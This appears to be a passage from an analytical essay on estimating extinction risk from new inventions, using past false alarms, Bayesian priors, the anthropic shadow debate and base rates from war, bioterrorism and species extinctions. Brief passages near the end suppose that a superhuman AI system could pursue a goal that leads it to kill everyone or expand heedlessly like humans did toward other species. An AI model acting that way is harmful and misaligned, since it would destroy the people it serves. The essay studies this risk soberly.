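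But the answer depends on how thoroughly experts have examined the new fear. An alarm that no expert has looked into resembles Teller's question in 1942 about whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, before Bethe had done the calculations, so it is relevant that Teller's fear proved unfounded. That case is a poor comparison for a fear that experts have studied for years and failed to refute. The analyst should compare the new fear with past ones at the same stage of examination.

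When a trial is unfinished, surviving it so far should count as only a fraction of a survival. Suppose nuclear arsenals will last 200 years and are equally dangerous in every year. The 81 years since 1945 are then about 0.4 of a trial and should count as 0.4 of a survival. The fraction is hard to estimate because nobody knows how long the arsenals will last.

An estimate of how dangerous inventions are once they exist should exclude technologies that nobody has built, such as grey goo or Teller's backyard bomb. They could count towards an estimate of how often feared ideas lead to extinction, a probability that is lower because many ideas are never built.

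The table shows how much these decisions matter. The lenient count includes all five cases, and the strict count leaves out those that were refuted, unfinished or unbuilt.

| Feared invention | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 0 (refuted before use) | 1 |
| Nuclear arsenals | 0 (still in existence) | 1 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1 | 1 |
| Particle colliders | 0 (refuted before use) | 1 |
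| Self-replicating machines | 0 (never built) | 1 |
| **Survivals** | **1** | **5** |
| **Jeffreys estimate for the next one** | **25%** | **8.3%** |

The one survival in the strict count is doubtful, because Berg and his colleagues wrote about infections and cancer, not extinction. Without it, the count is zero and the Jeffreys estimate is 50%. If the strict count keeps it and adds 0.4 for nuclear arsenals, the estimate is 21%. Listing the Bevalac, RHIC and the LHC separately brings the lenient count to seven and the estimate to 6.3%.

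The strict rules discard nearly all the evidence, so the 25% is not a sign of danger. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the strict count gives 0.99% and the lenient count gives 0.95%. Documented fears make the list fit the definition better, but there are too few of them to correct a poor prior.

The list can also leave out the more dangerous cases. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that people could have raised the strangelet fear before earlier heavy-ion experiments at Brookhaven and CERN. They thought those experiments, which ran at lower energies, were more likely than RHIC to produce a dangerous strangelet, though the chance was still immeasurably small. If the danger had been real, the earlier experiments would have been the more important test, but a count based on the fears of 1999 would start with RHIC.

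### Whether precautions explain the survivals

Beard and colleagues note that even assessing a risk can change it, since people who take a threat seriously may do more to prevent it. If people heed a warning about an invention and make it safer, the warning can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards.

How precautions affect the estimate depends on whether the next invention will get the same care. Suppose precautions halved the danger of each of Freitas-Groff's nine categories. If a new category gets the same precautions, the nine survivals count in full and the Jeffreys estimate is 5%. If it gets none, the survivals count as only 4.5, by the same method as for inventions of unequal danger, and the estimate rises to 9.1%. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future danger because it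 leaves out new defences, but add that economic development could also make the world more fragile.

The five cases differ in how much precautions could have contributed to the safe outcome. The fear of ignition led to calculations that reassured the physicists, and the test went ahead. Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to delay RHIC. In both cases, the research improved people's knowledge of the risk but probably did little to change the risk itself.

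Recombinant DNA is the case where precautions might have mattered most. No disaster followed when the rules were loosened, which is some evidence that the strict rules had not been preventing one and that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. This does not show that the early caution was a mistake, because nobody had that evidence in 1975 and the delay was short.

No comparable test exists for nuclear arsenals. Treaties, safer warhead designs, fear of retaliation and luck could all have contributed to the long absence of nuclear war, and there is only one history from which to judge how much each mattered. An analyst who credits the precautions should expect a new weapon without them to be more dangerous than this record suggests, and one who credits luck should expect the same of the existing arsenals too.

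### The argument from false alarms

Many people conclude from cases like these that, because predictions of doom have always been wrong, the next one is probably wrong too. As a claim about frequencies, this only restates the count of zero extinctions so far, and it deserves some weight. But people often use it to make a stronger claim, that the failed predictions discredit anyone who raises a new alarm.

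The writer Scott Alexander replies to the stronger claim in an essay on the "generalized anti-caution argument", released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if someone warns that something might happen this time and it doesn't, the warning was not a failed prediction.

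To see when he is right, suppose that after the first dose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless up to 100,000 mg. If it isn't, he thinks the smallest deadly dose is between 100 mg and 100,000 mg, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the dose in that range.

| Patient has survived | Chance that some dose up to 100,000 mg is deadly | Chance that doubling the dose kills |
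|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 5.0% |
| 250 mg | 46% | 5.4% |
| 500 mg | 43% | 5.7% |

Each false alarm makes it a little more likely that the drug is harmless. But if the drug is harmful, the deadly dose must lie in the smaller range that remains, so the danger of the next doubling rises slightly. The patient is wrong to treat the doses as exchangeable, because each one is larger than any before it.

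The patient's argument still has some merit, because a doctor who never lowered the 50%, however many doses the patient survived, would be ignoring evidence. A warning that fits any number of safe outcomes also can't be tested, so people who raise alarms should say how likely they think the disaster is and what would change their minds. After nine false alarms, someone who gave each invention a 50% chance of causing extinction should have lost most of her credibility, but someone who gave each a 5% chance should have lost little.

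The drug example fits a danger that grows in steps, such as ever larger bombs. It fits less well when the alarms concern unrelated things. Particle colliders and engineered viruses would kill people in entirely different ways, so surviving colliders is not like taking a small dose of a virus. Past alarms can still help us judge how reliable alarms are in general, but we can learn little from them about the virus itself.

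Another reply is that many of the alarms were not false. *The doomers were right*, a 2025 essay by algon33, reviews the usual examples of foolish fears, including Socrates's complaint that writing would weaken memory, and later warnings about coffee and television. The essay argues that much of what the critics predicted did happen, and that television and the internet, for example, made people worse at reading complex works. It says later generations remembered the warnings as silly because they had come to see the changes as normal, or even good.

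Some of these claims about harm are debatable, but the essay shows a weakness in the usual list. An alarm about memory or reading can be right or wrong without affecting the chance of extinction. Someone who compares a new fear of extinction to old fears about coffee is counting human survival as evidence in cases where nobody expected everyone to die.

### Judging old fears after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had supposedly ended and asked them to judge how likely each possible ending had been. They tended to give a higher probability to the ending he had told them was true, even when it had never happened.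 They were also poor at guessing how the conflict had looked to people who hadn't been told an ending.

An analyst who knows that an invention proved harmless may wrongly leave it off the list of feared inventions, which raises the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction.

Memories recorded later can mislead for the same reason. Soon after the war, Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1991 interview with Horgan, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain before the Trinity test. He may well have been certain, and may have been cautious in front of the senators out of politeness. But by 1991 he knew the results of the Oak Ridge measurements and of hundreds of nuclear tests. Compton, who according to Bethe had not seen the calculations, stayed worried for longer. Whether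 ignition was a reasonable fear in July 1945 therefore depends on whether we judge it by what Bethe knew or by what Compton knew.

Kapusta's history of the Bevalac contains a similar contrast. In 2008 he wrote that no one had seriously believed in the disaster. Yet a passage he had largely drafted for a 1993 article described closed-door meetings to decide whether to abandon the experiments. An analyst would probably list the Bevalac as a threatening invention if they relied on the article, but not if they relied on the later recollection.

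Documents written before the outcome was known are the best protection against this bias, but some are hard to obtain. When Kapusta asked the Berkeley laboratory for the 1979 report, the director's office had no official record of it. The report on atmospheric ignition remained secret until 1979. Scientists also have more reason to publish an analysis that reassures people than one that ends in doubt, so the available papers may overrepresent fears that were easy to refute.

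## What human survival can and cannot show

All the estimates so far treat survival as evidence, which is why nine survivals lower the Jeffreys estimate from 50% to 5%. But human extinction would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who counts past extinctions will find zero, however dangerous the inventions were. This is called an observation selection effect.

In Bayesian terms, the objection concerns the likelihood, the probability of the evidence at a given extinction rate p. The usual calculation multiplies the prior by (1 − p)⁹, the chance of surviving nine inventions. An objector would instead use the chance of nine survivals given that somebody is here to count them. That chance is 1 for every value of p, so the prior would stay unchanged. The Jeffreys estimate would remain 50% after nine inventions or after 81, and an estimate based on Beta(1, 99) would remain 1%.

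### The anthropic shadow

Nuño Sempere raised this objection in his comment on Harling's urn model. Suppose the true chance of extinction were 10% a year. After 250 years there would probably be no people left, but any survivors who used Laplace's rule would put the risk at 1/252, or 0.4% a year. Sempere compares this to a magic trick in which the performer guesses a card, which looks impressive the one time in 52 that the guess is right. He would rather work out the possible paths to extinction and how likely each one is, for example by studying nuclear close calls. Harling replied that Bostrom's black balls include catastrophes that leave survivors, so perhaps the selection effect doesn't apply. This is a fair point about lesser catastrophes, but Harling's calculation was about extinction.

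Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the problem its name. The shadow consists of the histories that nobody could observe because they leave no observers. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, which happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people exist now, the probability that the eruption happened is

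**PQ/(1 − P + PQ)**

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors would infer from their past a probability of 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe them out.

They write mainly about natural hazards, such as giant asteroids. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so the absence of such craters doesn't show that these asteroids are rare. They suggest using evidence from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing black hole from what they know about nearby stars, and this estimate hardly depends on the Earth's history.

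### Why survival is still evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and whether they could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. He imagines Jack, who belongs to a late generation on a planet where any supervolcanic eruption would be fatal. Jack could not have found an eruption in his past, but his generation's existence is still evidence that eruptions are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

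Thomas thinks the shadow argument gets much of its appeal from a misleading analogy. In the analogy, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her little or nothing about smaller fish. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are strong evidence that the pond contains no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so this fact alone doesn't settle what she can learn.

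Medical studies have the same problem. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, she learns almost nothing from finding that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If she had picked ten people on the diet when they were young and all of them had reached 100, she would have good evidence for the diet.

To decide which kind of case Jack is in, Thomas adds a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth and could have recorded an extinction there. No selection effect applies to her, so when she learns how long people on Earth have survived, she should conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack and Jill can share all the relevant facts about both planets. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". This matters only if being Jack is more likely at some eruption rates than at others. Thomas sees no reason to think it is, because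 at every rate their shared evidence leaves only two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and he considers them equally likely.

He also explains what is wrong with using the factor of 5.5 as a correction. Suppose that eleven periods have passed with one eruption, which people survived, and that people had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. An analyst wants to compare an eruption rate of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11.

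| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Which rate it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 280 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that people survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors will usually find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. The middle row shows this effect, but it is much weaker than the effect in the first row, because people would hardly ever survive eleven periods at a rate of 1/2. The evidence as a whole supports a rate close to the observed frequency. Thomas calls the mistake of overlooking the stronger effect base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake if she interprets a patient's test result without considering how common the disease is.

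*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar diagnosis by splitting the likelihood into two factors. If each of nine inventions has a chance p of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, the first factor is the chance that anyone is alive to count extinctions, (1 − p)⁹. The second is the chance that survivors count no extinctions, which is 1. The objection uses only the second factor.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

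The disagreement is partly about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Suppose that either every threatening invention has a 1% chance of causing extinction, or every one has a 20% chance. An analyst who initially gives these hypotheses equal weight would estimate a 10.5% chance of extinction from the first invention. Humanity would have a 91% chance of surviving nine inventions under the safer hypothesis and a 13% chance under the more dangerous one.

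| How the analyst treats survival | Weight on the 20% hypothesis | Chance that the next invention causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| As ordinary evidence | 13% | 3.4% |
| As given, because she exists | 50% | 10.5% |
| As a random person among all who will ever live | 35% | 12% |

The top row follows from Thomas's view. If 1,000 planets had the safer kind of invention and 1,000 had the more dangerous kind, about 914 of the safer planets and 134 of the more dangerous ones would still have people after nine inventions. A person on one of these surviving planets would have a 13% chance of being on a more dangerous one. Sempere is right that people on the more dangerous planets will tend to underestimate their risk, but most survivors would be on the safer planets.

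To get the middle row, the analyst has to assume that she was bound to find herself alive after nine inventions, whichever hypothesis was true. This is hard to defend, because the two hypotheses imply different chances that anybody would be alive. The assumption would make sense only if her 50% weight already took human survival into account, since she would then be wrong to count the same survivals again. The Jeffreys prior doesn't take them into account, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

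The bottom row comes from a form of the doomsday argument. The analyst reasons as if she had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity has a long future, she is unlikely to be one of the people alive today, so the fact that she is alive today is evidence for a short future. The figures assume that each generation is the same size, makes one invention and is followed by another generation unless the invention kills everyone. The estimate is higher than her initial 10.5% because this reasoning also makes extinction soon more likely under each hypothesis.

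Some philosophers avoid this result with the self-indication assumption, under which one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Here it exactly cancels the shift towards a short future and returns the estimate to 3.4%. Thomas prefers the simpler view that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, without first asking how the outcome would affect the number of people in the world. Otherwise, even predicting a coin toss could require a theory of how to treat one's own existence as evidence, if the result affected how many people would be born. He expects this step to be controversial, but notes that participants in the debate about the anthropic shadow have rarely discussed it.

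Thomas has the better argument, at least against the claim that we can learn nothing from survival. The Jeffreys estimate should fall to 5% after nine inventions, although that figure still depends on the prior and the list of inventions.

Looking for near misses is another check, and it doesn't depend on a theory of one's own existence. If a danger comes in degrees, people who survived a high risk should find many near misses in their past. A commenter on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thinks the anthropic shadow is a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes because scientists know of few or no near misses for total extinction. The check doesn't help with an invention that would either kill everyone or do no harm, because such an invention would leave no near misses.

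### Bounds on natural extinction

Human survival provides much firmer evidence about natural risks, because the record is so much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the combined risk from all natural causes, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ a year, which makes the chance of surviving for t years

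**e^(−μt)**

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared higher extinction rates with a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, according to fossils from Ethiopia. Surviving that long is only a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year as at 1 in 100 million, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000.

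| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate at which the record is 10 times less likely | Rate at which it is a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Possible modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the two bounds in the top row come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. Like the rule of three, they are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They also don't include a prior, and Thomas points out that someone who began with a strong enough belief in a high rate could still believe in one after seeing the record.

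Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the selection effect seriously enough to test for it. Their worry was that a species may need a long time to develop the science with which to study its own past. Every species that did so would then find a long record, even if it had been very lucky. They called the ability to make such observations "observerhood" and tried four assumptions about how humans reached it:

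- by a single step that was equally likely to happen in any year;
- by a single step that became more likely over time, perhaps as populations grew;
- by several steps in sequence;
- after a fixed length of time, with no element of chance.

If a species becomes an observer through a single step that is equally likely to happen in any year, the selection effect is small. Even if that step would normally take billions of years, the two bounds move only to about 1 in 53,000 and 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because only species that develop unusually fast live long enough to study their past when extinction rates are high. Suppose the step normally takes a million years, but species typically die out after a thousand. The few that become observers will do so after about a thousand years and find a short record of survival. Humans found a long one, which is evidence against high extinction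 rates even after allowing for the selection effect.

The bias becomes serious only when early observers are nearly impossible. If observers always take 200,000 years to develop, the method used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can infer nothing about the extinction rate from a record of that length. They find such a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put a species' chance of lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, though their own formula gives about 1 in 500 million. They ask why anyone who accepts luck on this scale should rule out a species that develops science unusually early. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development does not seem to have been fixed.

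Thomas agrees with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on the bounds and disagrees only about whether the test was necessary. By taking it as given that humans became observers, they left out the evidence that humans survived long enough to do so. When Thomas includes that evidence, he gets the original bounds under all four assumptions, including the fixed period.

Other species are a useful comparison because most of them could have died out without preventing humans from evolving. The median hominin species (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Ćirković and colleagues say it may have reduced the human population to about 1,000, and describe it as perhaps the one existential catastrophe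 that almost happened. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, their closest relatives should have suffered more.

### Risks that our ancestors did not face

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and human-caused climate change, because people 100,000 years ago faced none of them.

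If the danger varies over time, the method limits only the average rate over the whole period. An average of 1 in 87,000 a year over 200,000 years is consistent with almost no danger until 1945 and a great deal afterwards. For a danger that began 81 years ago, the same test gives a bound of about 2.8% a year, roughly 2,500 times higher than the bound for natural risks. Adding another 100,000 years to the early part of the record would not lower the 2.8% bound.

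Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but a risk of this size in a single year would be easy to miss in a 200,000-year record of human survival.

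Some dangers are partly natural, such as a disease that once would have died out in a single valley but can now travel by air. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have made natural diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the most optimistic bound, for them to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. The record of human survival is still useful in such cases, because anyone who claims that the risk is high has to explain what has increased it so much.

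### From natural dangers to new inventions

Freitas-Groff suggests that his estimate for inventions may be too high because it ignores how long humans have survived. His count already includes part of that record, because humans survived all nine of his categories within the same 200,000 years. Adding the full record would count those survivals twice. The rest of the record can lower the estimate only if natural dangers and new inventions have something in common.

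One candidate is how hard it is to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff argues that human extinction requires a very specific set of events, since almost everybody has to die at around the same time. The evidence for extinction risks in general may therefore be a guide to the right order of magnitude for a new one. To see what this involves, split the chance that an invention causes extinction into two parts:

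**P(extinction) = P(global catastrophe) × P(everyone dies, given a global catastrophe)**

Natural disasters can provide evidence about how many people survive a global catastrophe, but not about how often inventions cause one. Suppose an analyst thinks a new invention has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and starts with a uniform prior for the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The mean of that prior is 50%, so her estimate for extinction is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If she then learns that humanity has survived 20 natural catastrophes of similar severity, Laplace's rule lowers the 50% to 1/22 and her estimate to about 0.45%.

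But 200,000 years of survival could also mean that severe natural catastrophes are very rare. If none had happened in that time, the analyst would have learned nothing about how many people survive one, and her estimate would still be 5%. A low rate of natural extinction is therefore not enough to change her estimate. She also needs to know which disasters people lived through and how bad they were.

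She also has to assume that people would survive a man-made catastrophe about as well as a natural one. If she gives this assumption only a 50% chance of being true, and keeps her original 5% estimate for the case where it is false, the 20 natural catastrophes lower her overall estimate to 2.7%. More survivals would barely lower it further, because it can't fall below 2.5% while she gives a 50% chance that natural catastrophes are a poor guide.

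This doubt is reasonable. Freitas-Groff points out that killing every last person by accident is difficult, but that extinction is more likely if something pursues a goal that leads it to kill everyone. An army or a superhuman AI system, unlike an asteroid, might search for survivors. Natural disasters are a better guide to technologies that can only do harm by accident, such as a new industrial chemical. Humanity's long survival is a reason to lower Freitas-Groff's estimate somewhat, but how much depends on the technology.

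The evidence applies most directly when an invention repeats a natural process. Ćirković and colleagues think deep history is little guide to man-made dangers, with the one exception of particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already used the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety in 1983. Ćirković and colleagues reject that argument when the danger is a collapse of empty space, because of the selection effect.

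In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by considering when the Earth formed, which was fairly late in the history of the universe. If such collapses were frequent, observers would be more likely to live on a planet that formed early. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait for a collapse is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets about 4.5 billion years from survival alone, so in this case the correction changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

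Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, draws the opposite lesson from the Earth's long survival. He accepts the anthropic shadow and argues that humans are more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue, so that even small human actions could set it off. This would make technologies that disturb the climate more dangerous than they look. His argument assumes that we would observe a long history of survival however fragile the Earth was. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, billions of years without a sterilising catastrophe make such fragility less likely.

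## Smaller disasters, other comparisons and forecasts

An analyst who thinks the Jeffreys prior starts far too high needs evidence for a different starting value. With no past human extinctions to study, she has to look at smaller disasters, the fate of other species, or the opinions of people who have thought about the question. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would require events that were very improbable in the past or have never happened. Whichever evidence she picks, she will have to extrapolate beyond the cases it came from.

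### Near misses in elections

Stretching evidence works well over short distances. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. They split the problem into two parts:

**P(vote decides) = P(state is tied without it) × P(state decides the election, given a tie there)**

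A rough version of the estimate needs only past election results. About 18% of the state results they studied gave the Democrat between 48% and 52% of the vote. If results are spread evenly across that range, a state with two million voters has about a 1 in 440,000 chance of an exact tie. In two of the eleven elections from 1948 to 1988, switching 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. For a state with ten electoral votes, this implies about a 1 in 55 chance that a tie there would decide the election. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1 in 25 million chance that the state ties and decides the election. Their full model, which also used polls and economic data, gave about 1 in 10 million for a close election such as 1992.

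Near misses make this estimate believable. Of 20,597 elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, 49 by fewer than 100, and six by fewer than ten. The count falls roughly tenfold each time the margin does, and there is no reason for the pattern to change between ten votes and none. For landslide years, the model gave chances of one in hundreds of millions. Gelman and colleagues trusted those figures less because the figures depended on how the model treated very unlikely results.

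Extinction is more like the landslide years. The influenza of 1918 killed at most 5% of the world's population, so an analyst who extrapolates from 5% to 100% has no worldwide data for the range in between. The pattern could easily change within that range, because people in remote places or with rare genetic resistance might be much harder to kill than everybody else. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans, but some survived.

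### Deaths from biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated much further. They assumed that deaths in biological attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor:

**P(an attack kills at least x people) = x^(−α)**

Their calculation for terrorism has three steps:

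1. Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had put α at about 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer.
2. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000.
3. They assumed one attack a year, and a 10% chance that killing 5 billion people would lead to extinction. This gives a risk of about 1 in 700,000 a year.

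A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an α of 0.41, gave 1 in 2 million a year.

Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anybody, and those killed five people. The calculation therefore extrapolates from five deaths to a billion times as many, so a small change in α makes a large difference to the answer.

| α | Chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion | Extinction risk per year |
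|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 6.6 million |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their results as rough guesses and compare them with those of two other methods. One combines the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic with an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic would end in extinction or a permanent collapse. It gives an annual risk of between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.3 million. The other is an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Over the same 92 years, the power laws for terrorism and warfare together give about 0.017%, less than a hundredth of the survey figure.

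Part of this gap may come from the limits of each method. The power laws describe past attacks, so they leave out the possibility that new technology will put far worse weapons within reach of many more people, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk. The survey's respondents could take that possibility into account, but they gave quick guesses and had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

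A power law can also overestimate the risk of extinction. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds that the frequency of disasters since 1500 is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. Disasters that killed 1% of the population happened about twice a century, and disasters that killed 10% about once in five centuries. Extending this pattern to 100% would give one extinction every 5,000 years. Humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate, so either the frequency falls more steeply somewhere above 10% or the world has become far more dangerous since 1500.

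### The worst years of war

Historians have much better data on wars. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction* (2024), Vasco Grilo used estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. He fitted up to 111 types of probability distribution to the worst tenth of those years. He also fitted Pareto distributions, which follow a power law, to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years.

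| Method | Chance per year that a conflict kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Median of the fitted distributions | 0 |
| Pareto, worst 32 years | 0.0000000009% |
| Pareto, years with at least about 0.1% killed | 0.001% |
| Generalised Pareto, worst tenth of years | 0.035% |
| Mean of the fitted distributions | 0.59% |
| 95th percentile of the fitted distributions | About 5% |

The generalised Pareto is a more flexible family of distributions, and the mathematics of extreme events supports using it for this purpose. Another researcher, Stephen Clare, had fitted a Pareto distribution to a different set of war data and estimated a 0.95% chance of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099, or about 0.012% a year.

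Grilo rejects the highest figure because humanity would have had only about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving 601 years at that rate. He gives most weight to the worst years because he considers them the most informative about even worse ones. Frequencies fall steeply once deaths pass about 0.1% of the population, so his preferred estimates are astronomically low.

However, the worst years may be weaker evidence than they look. They were in the two world wars until Grilo corrected for missing records, which moved them to the early 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War. The correction relies on guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his guesses little better than wild. The worst 5% of years, about 30, all had death rates between 0.6% and 1%, so most of Grilo's 32 data points probably come from a single war. If so, the steep fall partly reflects how the data spread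 one war's deaths over its thirty years. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo's earlier analysis of wars since 1816, suggested treating each war as a single draw and suspected that counting by year had made the estimate too low.

The same commenter distrusted such tiny probabilities because almost no evidence could change them. The earlier analysis put the risk at about 1 in 16 trillion a year. To raise that to 1 in 1,000, an analyst would need evidence about 16 billion times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. She could hardly be that sure of her choice of distribution. If she gave the generalised Pareto result of 0.035% a year even a 1% chance of being right, her estimate would be at least 0.00035% a year, about 400,000 times the figure from the worst 32 years.

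Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, yet large wars remained rare. This is a fair point about muskets and artillery, but only the last 55 of his 601 years include nuclear weapons. For most of the period no army could have killed everyone, so those years are evidence of how often large wars happen, but very little evidence of how a war might end now.

### What newly capable species did to others

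Freitas-Groff collected several other groups of cases that might serve as a guide to superhuman AI. These are his weighted averages for the chance of extinction within fifty years, though for two groups he measured an outcome milder than extinction or extrapolated from very little data.

| Group of cases | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% |
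| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% |
| Species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 6.7% |

Across all the groups, he concludes that the starting estimate for extinction from AI by 2070 could reasonably lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Averaging the probabilities gives an overall estimate of about 4%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.03%, which is more than 100 times lower.

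The highest figure in the table is based on the extinctions that occurred as humans spread around the world. About half of all large animal species died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BC, in many places soon after people arrived. But other species might also count as unusually intelligent, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has driven another species to extinction. He therefore also calculated averages that include humans' relatives.

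| Species that count as newly capable | Average share of large animal species lost to each |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The eight living great apes, including humans | 6.25% |
| About 450 living primates | 0.11% |

This is the problem of the invention list again. The number of extinctions is the same in every row, and only the number of harmless cases changes. The 6.7% is an average over many such choices, with weights that Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition. (His summary gives 6.7%, but the part of his report that derives the figure gives 8.2%.)

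The large animals also died out over thousands of years, so he had to decide how much of that damage an AI system might do in fifty years. Under one of his assumptions, AI would act no faster than a biological species and would cause almost no extinctions in that time. Under another, its speed would depend on the amount of computation, and fifty years would be long enough for all of the damage.

He considers the objection that the animals died from hunting and disease, which may have nothing to do with AI. He answers that these are all ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI system might do the same. He has no strong view on whether the figure is too high or too low. Humans may get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans, but an AI system might also be further ahead of us than we were of the mammoths.

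### Known threats of extinction

The lowest figure in Freitas-Groff's table, 0.005%, comes from dangers such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological weapons, for which somebody has made an estimate based on at least some data. It is the average chance that a given threat both arises within fifty years and kills everyone, which is slightly different from the chance that the next invention causes extinction. The figure is low partly because most of the time no large asteroid is on its way.

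Freitas-Groff also estimated how likely extinction is once an asteroid strike or a biological attack has happened. The average is 0.12%, more than 20 times as high. He thinks this figure becomes more relevant the more the danger from AI is concentrated around its arrival. It also matches our question better, because we want the chance of extinction once somebody has made a threatening invention. But the match is loose, because the average covers only those two kinds of event, and most biological attacks are far too small to threaten humanity.

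### Two base rates for one event

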